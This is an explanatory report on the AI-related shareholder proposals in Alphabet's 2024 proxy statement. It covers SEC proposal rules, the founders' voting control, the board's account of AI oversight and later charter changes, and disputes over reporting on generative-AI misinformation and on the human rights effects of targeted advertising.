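# Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement and its shareholder proposals on AI

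## What was on the ballot and how votes were counted

Alphabet Inc., the parent company of Google, filed the proxy statement for its annual shareholders' meeting on 26 April 2024. The meeting took place online on 7 June. In a proxy statement, a company listed in the United States sets out what its shareholders will vote on and how the board would like them to vote. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) lists fourteen items, two from the board and twelve from shareholders. Three of the shareholder proposals concerned artificial intelligence: one on how the board oversees it, one on misinformation from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) and one on AI-driven targeted advertising. The board opposed all twelve shareholder proposals. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes.

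Few shareholders of a large company attend its meeting. They vote by proxy instead, authorising someone else, normally a company officer, to cast their votes as they instruct. Before the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), companies often sent out proxy cards that gave management sweeping discretion, sometimes for several years, and did not always tell shareholders everything that would come up at the meeting. Congress responded in 1934 with a law that let the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulate how companies solicit proxies. A company may now send out a proxy card only with or after a proxy statement containing the information the SEC requires.

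### How a proposal gets into the proxy statement

The SEC has required companies to print shareholders' proposals since 1942. It reasoned that state law let shareholders raise certain matters at a meeting, and that a company misled them if it asked for their proxies without mentioning a proposal it knew was coming. Small investors can qualify under the current version, Rule 14a-8. Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the text of the rule as amended in 2020, a shareholder needs $2,000 of shares held for three years, $15,000 held for two or $25,000 held for one. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. The shares must carry a vote on the proposal, so Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares do not count.

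Each person may file one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words including its supporting argument. The proponent must offer times to talk with the company, keep the shares until the meeting, and present the proposal there or send someone to do it. Shareholders may, and often do, file through a representative. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, filed proposal 12 for the shareholder Stephen Schewel, and the Shareholder Association for Research & Education filed proposal 13 for the United Church of Canada Pension Plan.

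A company that wants to leave a proposal out can point to a procedural fault, such as missing proof of ownership, which the shareholder then has 14 days to repair. Otherwise it needs one of thirteen substantive grounds. Among them:

- the proposal is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law;
- carrying it out would break the law;
- the company has already substantially done what the proponent wants;
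- a similar proposal won too little support in earlier years;
- the proposal deals with the company's ordinary business operations.

A company that wants to omit a shareholder proposal must file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before the final proxy statement, and it bears the burden of persuasion. In practice, it asks SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if the company omits the proposal. These letters are not binding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they largely determine which proposals reach a vote.

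If the proposal stays in the proxy statement, the board may include an opposition statement, for which the rule sets no word limit. In Alphabet's 2024 filing, proposals 11 and 13 each took a single page, while the board's reply to each ran onto a second. The company must show the proponent its reply at least 30 days before filing, and the proponent can complain to the SEC staff if they find anything materially false or misleading in it.

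### The AI proposals at Apple and Disney

In the months before Alphabet's filing, Apple and Disney sought permission to omit shareholder proposals on AI, testing whether the ordinary-business ground covered the subject. Funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labour unions, had asked both companies to report on how they used AI and on any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. The Disney proposal, which four New York City pension funds co-filed, also asked about the board's role in overseeing that use.

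Their lawyers made nearly the same argument. They said the company used AI in almost everything it did, so a report on its use could cover product research, supply chains, financial planning and other matters that shareholders cannot sensibly supervise at an annual meeting. They cited many staff decisions that had let companies omit proposals about their "choice of technologies", including a proposal urging the Californian utility PG&E to offer analogue electricity meters instead of smart ones. Apple's lawyers added that bias against employees and the replacement of workers were old management problems that could arise with or without AI.

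The SEC staff refused both requests on 3 January 2024. The SEC's letter to Apple (2024) and the SEC's letter to Disney (2024) give the reason in the same sentence, that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company", and neither explains further. According to Disney's lawyers, the test behind the phrase comes from a November 2021 staff bulletin, under which the staff consider whether a proposal raises an issue with broad societal impact, regardless of its significance for the particular company. The refusals therefore imply that the staff saw corporate use of AI as such an issue. The staff gave the same answer in the same words in the SEC's letter to Paramount (2024), dated 19 April, a week before Alphabet filed its proxy statement.

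These refusals went against the season's trend. Gerber (2024) reports in *Shareholder Proposal No-Action Requests in the 2024 Proxy Season* that companies made about 50% more no-action requests than the year before, and that the staff granted more than two-thirds of them, up from roughly 56%. According to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024), the union federation had AI proposals pending at four more technology companies, and its deputy investment director, Brandon Rees, thought the decisions could lead to agreements with Apple and Disney. A proponent who is sure of a place on the ballot can offer to withdraw its proposal in return for an agreement.

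Alphabet did not try to keep any AI proposal off its ballot. The SEC's *2023-2024 No-Action Responses Issued Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8*, the staff's list for the season, has only one Alphabet entry, which concerns climate. Zevin Asset Management had asked for a report on whether the company's lobbying matched its climate commitments, and Alphabet wanted to omit the proposal because a similar one had drawn too few votes in 2023. Zevin withdrew it, and the SEC declared the matter moot in its letter to Alphabet (2024) of 20 February. Alphabet had submitted its request on 6 February, exactly 80 days before it filed the proxy statement and five weeks after the Apple and Disney decisions. By then its lawyers could have seen that an ordinary-business objection to an AI proposal would probably fail, but the company has not explained whether that is why they raised none.

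### The fourteen items

The board recommended a vote for the first two items and against all the others.

1. Election of ten directors
2. Ratification of Ernst & Young as auditor for 2024
3. A bylaw amendment to make directors' pay subject to shareholders' approval
4. A report on the risks of omitting "viewpoint" and "ideology" from the equal employment policy
5. A report on the risks of electromagnetic radiation and wireless technology
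6. A policy of disclosing directors' political and charitable giving
7. A report on climate risks to members of the company's retirement plan
8. A report on lobbying
9. Equal voting rights for shareholders
10. A report on misinformation about reproductive healthcare
11. AI Principles and board oversight of AI
12. A report on misinformation and disinformation from generative AI
13. A human rights impact assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising
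14. A report on children's online safety

Only proposals 11, 12 and 13 mention AI in their requests. Proposals 10 and 14 also deal with online harm and are easily grouped with them. In proposal 10, the Educational Foundation of America and a co-filer asked the board to assess how well Alphabet's policies reduce false or misleading content about reproductive health care. In proposal 14, the investment firm Boston Common Asset Management asked for a report on children's safety online, mainly on YouTube.

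Before giving its reasons for opposing twelve proposals, the board explains how it judges them. It considers whether the company already does or discloses something similar, whether the proposal fits the company's long-term interests, and who the proponent is and what they want. It complains of proponents who seem to want publicity and who keep their proposals on the ballot even when talks are progressing. In its replies to the AI proposals, the board relies mostly on the first consideration, repeatedly answering that suitable oversight, policies or reporting already exist.

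### What a winning vote would have done

A shareholder proposal has very little legal force, even if it passes. State corporate law puts the board in charge of running a company, and the SEC long ago concluded that shareholders generally cannot use a resolution to order the board to act. Most proposals are therefore recommendations, which lawyers call "precatory". A board that loses such a vote can ignore it, though doing so somewhat damages its standing with investors.

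The main exception is a change to the bylaws, the company's internal rules. Proposal 3, submitted by John Chevedden, was written to amend the bylaw on directors' pay directly rather than ask the board to act. The amended bylaw would fix their pay at $1 a year unless shareholders approved more in advance.

Proposals 11 and 12 use the usual wording, in which shareholders "request" that the board do something. In proposal 13, shareholders "direct" the board to publish an assessment. Under a note to Rule 14a-8, SEC staff presume that a proposal drafted as a recommendation is proper under state law unless the company shows otherwise. A proposal that directs the board does not get this presumption, so Alphabet had an argument for excluding proposal 13 that it lacked against the other two, but did not use it. Proposal 13 probably would not have been binding even if it had passed, because Alphabet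 is a Delaware corporation and state law leaves decisions such as publishing an assessment of its advertising to directors. All three proposals were therefore advisory in practice, and the board seems to have read proposal 13 this way too, since its reply refers to "the requests of this proposal".

In 2024, a proposal was safer from exclusion if it was worded as a request rather than a requirement. SEC chairman Paul Atkins put that in doubt in October 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, he expressed "high confidence" that SEC staff would let companies omit such requests, called precatory proposals, as improper under Delaware law if a lawyer's opinion supported the claim.

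### Counting the votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten, and Class C shares carry none. Anyone who held Class A or Class B shares at the close of business on 9 April 2024, the record date, could vote at the June meeting. Alphabet reports the number of shares in each class and the founders' holdings on that date, which is enough to calculate the founders' share of the vote.

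| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 0 | 389,051,160 | 3.89 billion | 26.7% |
| Sergey Brin | 0 | 363,474,028 | 3.63 billion | 25.0% |
| Everyone else | 5,877,442,707 | 114,469,223 | 7.02 billion | 48.3% |
| Total | 5,877,442,707 | 866,994,411 | 14.55 billion | 100% |

The fund manager Vanguard owned 493.8 million Class A shares, which gave it 3.4% of the votes. Page had fewer Class B shares than that but about eight times as many votes. The founders' Class B shares made up roughly 6% of all Alphabet shares, including the 5.6 billion Class C shares.

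To pass, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, and entitled to vote on the item. Abstentions count toward that total, so they have the same effect as votes against. When shareholders who own their shares through a broker give no instructions, the broker may vote only on routine items, and the only routine item in 2024 was the vote on the auditor. On every other item, those shares become broker non-votes, which count toward the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting) but not toward the total used to determine a majority.

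A proposal with 45 votes in favour, 40 against and 15 abstentions fails, with 45 out of 100. If those 15 were broker non-votes instead, it would pass with 45 out of 85. The board also benefits when a shareholder returns a valid proxy card without marking a choice, because the company's proxy holders then vote as the board recommends, which was against items 3 to 14.

No shareholder proposal could pass if Page and Brin both opposed it. They had 7.53 billion votes and everyone else had 7.02 billion. If every other shareholder had voted in favour, support would have reached only 48.3%. With three-quarters of the other votes present and all in favour, it would have been about 41%. Abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The founders did have to act together, because Page's 26.7% alone could not block a proposal that all the other votes supported. If both stayed away, no proposal could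 pass either, because the quorum was a majority of all the voting power and the remaining shareholders did not have one.

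## The board's account of AI oversight and the proposal to put it in writing

The board's main reason for opposing proposal 11 was that Alphabet already oversaw AI well. The 2024 filing describes this oversight in the chair's letter, a summary headed "Responsible AI", one executive's biography, the pages on committees and risk, and the board's reply to the proposal. Together, these passages describe four layers of oversight.

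### The four layers

The lowest layer is the teams that review products. Alphabet says it has built its AI reviews into its company-wide risk management system, so that AI issues get what it calls a "first-line" review. Its AI governance teams work with colleagues in privacy, security, and trust and safety, and with specialists in fields such as machine learning, law and human rights. In its reply to proposal 11, the board does not say how many reviews there were or give an example of a product that a review delayed or changed.

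The next layer of oversight is senior managers, who the board says work every day on putting the AI Principles into practice. These are Google's published commitments on how it develops and uses AI, first issued in 2018. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, co-chairs the AI Responsibility Council, according to his biography, which does not explain what the council decides or who else sits on it. The board does not mention the council in its reply to proposal 11, where it would have been useful evidence.

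The Audit and Compliance Committee sits above management and had three independent directors in 2024. Roger Ferguson, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led it. The others were Robin Washington, a former finance chief of the drug company Gilead Sciences, and Marty Chávez, a former finance and technology chief at Goldman Sachs with a master's degree in computer science. The board says that senior managers regularly briefed the committee on new AI technology, its use in products and the business plans for it. But AI is not among the committee's duties listed on page 30. Those include auditors, financial statements, employee complaints, the compliance programme, and risks from data privacy and security, competition, civil and human rights, sustainability and reputation.

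The full board has final responsibility for risk. Its chair, John Hennessy, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, writes that reports from the committee and management have kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI strategy. According to page 13, full board meetings have "regularly and extensively covered" the subject.

The filing does not give enough detail to check the board's account of its AI oversight. The board met six times in 2023 and the committee eight times, but Alphabet does not disclose how many of those meetings covered AI, how long those discussions lasted, or what the directors decided. According to the board's account, nearly everything the directors learned about AI came from the managers whose work they were supposed to oversee. The board and its committees can hire outside advisers, but the account does not mention any.

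### What Trillium wanted added

Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund, run by the Boston investment firm Trillium Asset Management, was the lead filer of proposal 11, and its co-filers included two communities of Benedictine sisters. The filers asked the board to amend the "purpose" section of the charter that sets out the Audit and Compliance Committee's responsibilities. The amendment would make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles".

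The second duty is much more demanding than the first. A committee that must ensure complete implementation fails whenever managers fall short, even if it oversaw them competently. Board committees more often promise to oversee, review and discuss. The board could have objected to the word "ensuring", but did not mention it in its reply.

The proponents argued that Google was not living up to its AI Principles, and they relied mainly on press reports from 2023. In August, the *New York Times* reported on a Google project in which generative AI would perform at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including giving life advice. The newspaper called this a departure from Google's earlier caution. In September, Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive accounts. A commentator called the result "a mess" and was surprised that Google had released something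 so erratic. Google gave privacy assurances but warned users not to send Bard data they would not want a reviewer to see. The proponents also cited reports that YouTube advertising might be breaking children's privacy law.

All of this evidence concerns Google's products and how quickly it released them. It gives some reason to doubt that Google was following its principles on safety and privacy, but it does not show what the directors knew or whether a different charter would have changed anything. The proponents addressed the board's role more directly when they wrote that they could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between the AI Principles and the company's financial goals. The board did not explain this in its reply.

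### The board's reply

The board argued that AI was "already subsumed" in the charter's existing risk categories. It reasoned that AI could affect any of the risks Alphabet faces, from finance and competition to child safety and human rights, so a duty to oversee those risks included a duty to oversee AI. The board also said that broad categories let the committee be "nimble and flexible" as risks change, and that whether the charter named a topic did not indicate how much time the committee spent on it.

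The first argument is reasonable, because AI runs through most of Alphabet's products and a privacy failure in a chatbot still falls under privacy. The argument about flexibility is weaker. Trillium wanted to add a subject to the committee's list and keep all the others, which would leave the committee just as free to look into anything else.

The claim that the charter's wording does not matter conflicts with other parts of the filing. On page 12, and again in its reply to proposal 13 on targeted advertising, the board tells shareholders that responsibility for human rights is "specifically codified" in the committee's charter, and offers this as evidence of good oversight. It is hard to see why such wording would be reassuring about human rights but have "no incremental benefit" for AI.

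### Trillium's answer

Trillium Asset Management responded on 8 May 2024 with an exempt solicitation, a public letter that urges shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their proxies. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) makes three main arguments for naming AI in the charter.

The first is the precedent set by Microsoft, which had already put "responsible artificial intelligence" in the charter of its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. A large AI developer can therefore name the subject in a charter without obvious difficulty. Microsoft did not choose its audit committee, though, so its example does not show that an audit committee is the right place for AI oversight.

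Trillium also pointed out that Alphabet's charter already named data privacy, security, and civil and human rights, and it considered AI at least as important. This was probably its best argument, because the board had never explained why some subjects that affect the whole business belonged in the charter and AI did not.

Its third argument was accountability, since a named duty would give shareholders a clearer basis for voting against directors, pressing them in meetings or suing them. Trillium suspected that the board opposed the change in order to limit its own liability, but offered no evidence. The board may have wanted to avoid a new charter request for every topic shareholders care about.

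Trillium went too far when it compared Alphabet with three forms of acceptable oversight described by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote. By Trillium's summary, a company can use any of the following:

- the full board or a committee is responsible for AI, or the company reports that one of them considered it during the year;
- at least one director has AI expertise;
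- the company has an AI ethics board or a similar body.

Trillium wrote that, apart from "unsupported assertions" in the board's reply, Alphabet appeared to meet none of the criteria. But on page 13, outside that reply, Alphabet discloses that the board and the committee oversee AI risks and that full board meetings regularly cover AI. This meets the first criterion, which concerns what a company assigns or reports. Whether Alphabet meets the second depends on what counts as expertise. The board included Hennessy, Google's two founders and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive who turned the company's strategy towards AI, but no director's biography mentioned AI research. The AI Responsibility Council might meet the third, although Alphabet tells shareholders almost nothing about the council.

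Trillium had a stronger case when it complained that the board gave few specifics. It cited a January 2024 press report that Google was restructuring the small team that had been its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, and that the team had lost its leader. In its reply three months later, the board praised the company's internal governance but did not mention these reported changes, so shareholders could not tell whether the lower layers of oversight still worked as they had the year before.

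### A lawsuit changes the committees

Shareholders had raised concerns about the committee's workload before. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), a proposal for that year's meeting, questioned whether the Audit and Compliance Committee could properly oversee privacy, content management and AI. The proposal won 8.4% of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of religious and other investors. To settle a lawsuit about competition, Alphabet agreed two years later to set up a separate risk committee.

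The case was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors and executives on the company's behalf. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the defendants included Pichai, Page and Brin. The shareholders held them responsible for anticompetitive practices in businesses including search, advertising and the Google Play app store. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) reports that the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 9 April 2025. Alphabet would spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and create a board risk and compliance committee and a committee of senior vice presidents reporting to Pichai.

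In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin noted that Alphabet had promised to spend $500 million in total, not $500 million more than it would have spent anyway, and asked how much it had already planned to spend. At a hearing three weeks later, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Prelim Settlement Approval Hearing Transcript* (2025), she said the sum had at first "looked pretty good" to her, until she thought to ask about its history. The new committee was more clearly a change, and the plaintiffs' lawyers listed it first among the benefits in Scott+Scott's *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025).

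Lin approved the settlement on 30 September 2025. She awarded the lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. She entered final judgment on 22 October and kept the court's power to enforce the reforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Both new committee charters are also dated 22 October.

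The case partly supports both sides of the 2024 argument. The old charter listed competition among the risks, and that had not prevented the conduct that led to the lawsuit, so Trillium could not promise that a line about AI would prevent failures. But the parties to the settlement considered the formal division of duties among directors worth bargaining over, which is hard to reconcile with the board's claim that such wording has little practical importance.

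### What the new charters leave out

The two charters now in force are those of Alphabet's *Audit Committee* and its *Risk and Compliance Committee*. The table compares the risks they list with those in the old charter, as the 2023 proposal quoted it.

| Charter | Risks listed |
|---|---|
| Audit and Compliance Committee, before October 2025 | Finance, operations, privacy and security, competition, law and regulation, compliance, human and civil rights, sustainability, reputation |
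| Audit Committee, revised 22 October 2025 | Finance; operations and infrastructure |
| Risk and Compliance Committee, adopted 22 October 2025 | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with laws and regulations |

Neither new charter mentions AI. The language on civil and human rights that Alphabet added in 2020 is gone, as are the references to data privacy and security. Trillium had complained that it was inconsistent to name privacy and human rights but not AI, and it wanted AI added. Alphabet instead removed the inconsistency by dropping the other topics.

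The new committee has the same three members and chair as the Audit Committee, so it adds meetings and a separate agenda but no new directors. Its charter requires at least four meetings a year. It held one in the last months of 2025, while the Audit Committee held thirteen that year, up from eight in 2023.

### The 2026 proposal and the board's new answer

The Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), which had filed proposal 13 in 2024, filed a proposal on board oversight in 2026 for the same pension plan. Proposal 12 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) would have the board give the Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI development and of AI risks to human rights. The committee would review significant AI matters and discuss them with the full board. This duty is more modest than "ensuring" complete implementation,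 and the board would have found it harder to call unworkable.

The choice of committee is odd, because by 2026 the Audit Committee's risk duties covered only finance, operations and infrastructure. The Risk and Compliance Committee would have been a better fit for AI and human rights. The proposal also cites the lawsuit settlement as an example of what weak AI governance can cost, although the suit was about competition. Its more general point, that fixing poor oversight later can be expensive, does not depend on that example.

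SHARE made a fuller case in a letter to shareholders five days after the filing. The *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on technical infrastructure, rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. It lists recent legal costs linked to AI products, including $68 million to settle claims that Google Assistant had secretly listened to users' conversations. It also lists more companies that have put AI in a committee charter, including Meta, for generative AI, and Accenture, whose audit committee reviews AI among the company's main risks.

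Figures SHARE cites from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis suggest that Alphabet is now in the minority among its largest peers. In 2026, 63% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, had assigned AI oversight to a particular committee. Almost half of the American investors surveyed wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document.

In its 2026 reply, the board again used the phrase "nimble and flexible" but assigned responsibility for AI differently. In 2024, it had said that the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter already covered AI and that both the committee and the full board oversaw it. In 2026, it put the full board first, saying that the entire board, "not just a single committee", oversees AI strategy. The Risk and Compliance Committee handles AI-related risks "as needed", the Audit Committee handles finance and infrastructure, and the Compensation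 Committee handles AI talent. The board also said that its directors' technical expertise made "prescriptive charter updates unnecessary". It did not mention the removal of the human rights wording, although the proposal had criticized that removal directly.

The case for this arrangement is sensible. If AI is central to Alphabet's whole business, the full board should discuss it, and handing it to three directors could make the others pay less attention. SHARE replied that spreading the work over several committees blurs who is accountable. The new charter gives SHARE's objection some support. Under the charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for risks that the board or another committee oversees directly, and the board now says that it oversees AI directly. Read literally, the charter could therefore leave the new committee with no AI duties. Only the phrase "as needed"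 in a reply to shareholders suggests otherwise.

In 2024 the board told shareholders that a change to the charter would bring them no added benefit. The chair's 2026 letter also weakens that claim. Hennessy writes that the "committee charter updates underscore our mandate" to strengthen risk management, particularly as the board considers emerging technology and generative AI. He presents the changes as a sign of the board's commitment to oversight and does not mention the lawsuit.

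Events since 2024 also show the limits of Trillium's proposal. The board adopts its committees' charters and can rewrite them without a shareholder vote. If it had accepted proposal 11, it could still have deleted the sentence on AI in October 2025, when it deleted the words on human rights. But SHARE could object to the human rights deletion only because that duty had been in writing. The AI duties that the board described in 2024 were never in the charter, so shareholders had to compare two opposition statements to notice that the board described them differently in 2026.

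## The proposals on AI misinformation and targeted advertising

The proponents of proposals 12 and 13 wanted Alphabet to publish reports on harms that its AI might cause. The board answered both proposals by listing policies it already had, and the proponents objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether those policies worked.

### What Arjuna asked for

Proposal 12 covered misinformation, which is false information of any kind, and disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose. Arjuna Capital and its co-filers requested a report within a year of the meeting, with annual updates. It was to contain:

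- the risks to Alphabet's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from its part in generating, spreading or amplifying false information through generative AI;
- the steps the company planned to take to remedy the harm;
- how it would measure whether those steps worked.

In a letter to shareholders on 3 May 2024, Arjuna Capital argued that Google had rushed out its AI products to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 and sped up its AI reviews. In March 2023, two employees who reviewed AI products recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard, which they thought could make inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Google released it that month.

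In February 2023, Google advertised Bard on Twitter with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before James Webb's launch (Fortune, 2023).

Arjuna wrote that the mistake set off an 11% drop in Alphabet's shares, worth $100 billion. It cited a story by the broadcaster NPR, but the copy published by Connecticut Public (2023) gives a fall of 9% and the same $100 billion, and the web address in Arjuna's footnote contains the words "dropped 9%". The 11% figure is also inconsistent with the $100 billion, because Fortune put Alphabet's value the week before at $1.35 trillion, and 11% of that is nearly $150 billion. The letter also lists Turkey and Ukraine among the countries with presidential elections in 2024, although Turkey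 had held its election in 2023 and Ukraine, under martial law, held none.

The second failure came in February 2024, when Gemini, the successor to Bard, produced pictures of Nazis as people of colour. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called this "completely unacceptable". Arjuna put the resulting loss in market value at $96 billion, while the URL of the article it cites gives "nearly $97 billion". Neither figure separates the effect of the images from that of other news about the company. The Bard figure has the same problem, because Google held an event in Paris to show off the chatbot on the day the shares fell, and investors may have been reacting to that as well.

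The image failure also supports Arjuna's case because a measure meant to reduce bias produced historically false images, and Google released the product without catching the problem. Google explained at the time that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

Arjuna also cited tests of deliberate misuse, in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked Bard to play a role. Bard produced false narratives without any warning on 78% of the topics they tried. This is good evidence that someone who wanted disinformation could get it, but little evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter a falsehood.

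### What the 27% figure measured

The proposal cited a 27% rate of "hallucinations", or invented information, in Google's Palm chat technology, the highest among the systems tested. The figure came from a *New York Times* article about research by Vectara, a start-up founded by former Google employees.

Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes a test in which each model was given about a thousand documents, many of them news articles, and asked to summarize them using only the text. A small model trained for the purpose then checked whether each summary was consistent with its document. In the results for 1 November 2023, 27.2% of summaries by Google's PaLM-Chat were judged inconsistent, compared with 12.1% for Google's PaLM and 3.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

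PaLM-Chat wrote far more than it was asked for, averaging 221 words per summary compared with 81 for GPT-4. Given a single sentence about the Indian film director Veeru Devgan, it added a list of his relatives and films. It credited him with a film that someone else directed and called his brother his son.

The 27% is the share of summaries with unsupported material, some of which might have been true, not the share of Bard's answers that were false. The model that judged the summaries can also err, as the computer scientist James Zou warned in DT Next's *Beware*, a reprint of the *Times* article. Vectara's researchers thought rates might be higher on tasks less tightly controlled than summarising, so the figure could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

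It was also out of date by the time shareholders voted, because Google launched Gemini in December 2023, a month after the test. Vectara later improved its judging model and, in late 2025, replaced the documents with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones. Ecosyste.ms keeps an August 2025 copy of the scores on the older set, and Vectara published the first results on the new one.

| Test | Google model | Summaries judged inconsistent |
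|---|---|---|
| Original documents, November 2023 | PaLM-Chat | 27.2% |
| Original documents, November 2023 | PaLM | 12.1% |
| Original documents, newer judging model, August 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% |
| Harder documents, late 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Harder documents, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Google's models had clearly improved at the original task. The rates on the harder documents cannot be compared with the 27%, but they show that the problem persisted. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, did much worse than the small, cheap Flash-Lite, which had the lowest rate of any model Vectara listed.

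Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reports that one version did better than its rivals at avoiding hallucination in benchmarks. Those benchmarks were a different kind of test from Vectara's, so the results cannot be compared.

Products built on these models can also cite sources that don't support their claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, in which one claim in nine lacked support in its cited source.

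### The board's reply to proposal 12

The board conceded that language models "occasionally produce incorrect or inaccurate outputs" and described Alphabet's safeguards. Google trained its models with human feedback, had people inside and outside the company try to provoke problematic output, and used programs called classifiers to detect and block it. A "double check response" button in Gemini let users compare an answer with Google Search results. For elections, Google directed people to official voting information, banned demonstrably false claims that could undermine participation, and required advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content.

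These measures are relevant and address the request for remedies fairly well. But the board did not report an error rate, how much the classifiers caught or missed, or how many people pressed the button. The button also helps only users who already suspect that something is wrong.

Arjuna mainly answered that shareholders needed an account of how well Google's policies worked, and that without one they were "left to simply trust" the company. Open MIC, a co-filer and non-profit organisation that campaigns through shareholder proposals, makes the same argument in *Generative AI & Disinformation*. It accepted that Alphabet had set up guardrails but said that nobody could judge their strength without measurements. It asked the company to measure itself against its own standards and publish the result once a year.

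The board's best evidence was two reports it mentioned that were made under EU rules, neither of which Arjuna's letter discussed. One was a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online services to examine each year how they might harm fundamental rights, elections and public health, and what they are doing about those risks. The other was Google's report under the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Companies use these reports to describe their measures against disinformation and give some figures by country.

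Together, these reports supplied part of what Arjuna wanted. They covered risks to the public, remedies and, to some extent, measurement, but not the risks to Alphabet's own operations and finances. They also concerned Europe, whereas the proposal named elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia. The Digital Services Act covered Google Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping, but not Gemini as a separate service. The act lets companies publish their assessments after outside auditors have finished, and the first ones came out in late 2024. Shareholders voting in June therefore apparently could not yet read the assessment that the board offered as an example of public reporting.

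A fuller report would also have had difficulties. Simon Hughes, who led Vectara's research, said there was no definitive way to determine how often chatbots hallucinate. Google's scores on Vectara's tests alone run from under 1% to over 27%, so a company free to choose its own test could easily choose a flattering one, and Arjuna's request left that choice to the board. Annual updates would have helped only if Google had used the same method each year or explained each change.

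### How targeted advertising can discriminate

Proposal 13 was about advertising, which brought in more than $237 billion in 2023, over three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue. SHARE asked for an independent third party to assess how Google's AI-driven targeting affected human rights, and for the assessment to be published on the company's website by 1 June 2025.

In its letter of 1 May 2024, SHARE explained how targeted advertising works. Companies track people across the web, largely with third-party cookies, which are small files that let one company recognise the same browser on many other companies' sites. They may also buy data or get it through sharing agreements. Algorithms infer each person's interests from this data. When someone opens a page, advertisers compete for its ad space in an automated auction that takes into account the audience each one wants.

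An advertiser can discriminate directly by excluding a group, for example by hiding a job ad from women, or indirectly by choosing postcodes where few members of the group live. The system can also skew the audience without the advertiser requesting it. If men have clicked on similar job ads more often, an algorithm that predicts clicks may show the new one mostly to men. Rules about what advertisers may select do not prevent this, and outsiders cannot easily see it happening.

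SHARE offered little evidence that Google's system did any of this. It cited research on racial discrimination in targeted advertisements for college scholarships in New York, and a study in which gender-neutral internet searches gave male-dominated results. The second study was about search, and the letter reports no test of who sees Google's advertisements for jobs, homes or loans. The missing evidence weakens the claim that harm was occurring, but it is also a reason to want an assessment, since Google holds the data that would show whether it was.

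The proposal also overstated the law by stating that the EU's AI Act treats activities related to targeted advertising as high-risk and requires a fundamental rights assessment of them. The act's high-risk list includes targeted job advertisements but not targeted advertising in general, and the assessment requirement applies mainly to public bodies and providers of public services.

SHARE cited Google's celebrity recognition tool, which identifies famous people in images, as a precedent. Google had commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess the tool's human rights impact, and published an executive summary of the assessment in 2019. SHARE argued that advertising systems affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny. The precedent shows that Google could commission such an assessment and publish a summary of the findings without evident harm, but it does not show that the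 same method would scale from one narrow tool to the whole advertising business.

### The board's reply and SHARE's criticism

The board relied first on Alphabet's Human Rights Program, a central team that advises product groups, carries out human rights checks and consults outside experts. It also cited wording on human rights in the committee's charter, and deleted that wording the following year. SHARE replied that Alphabet had endorsed the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These call for companies whose operations pose risks of severe harm to report formally and publicly, with enough information for outsiders to judge whether the company's response is adequate. The board's description of the team did not meet that standard, because it gave no finding about advertising. The principles do not require every such report to come from an independent assessor, however.

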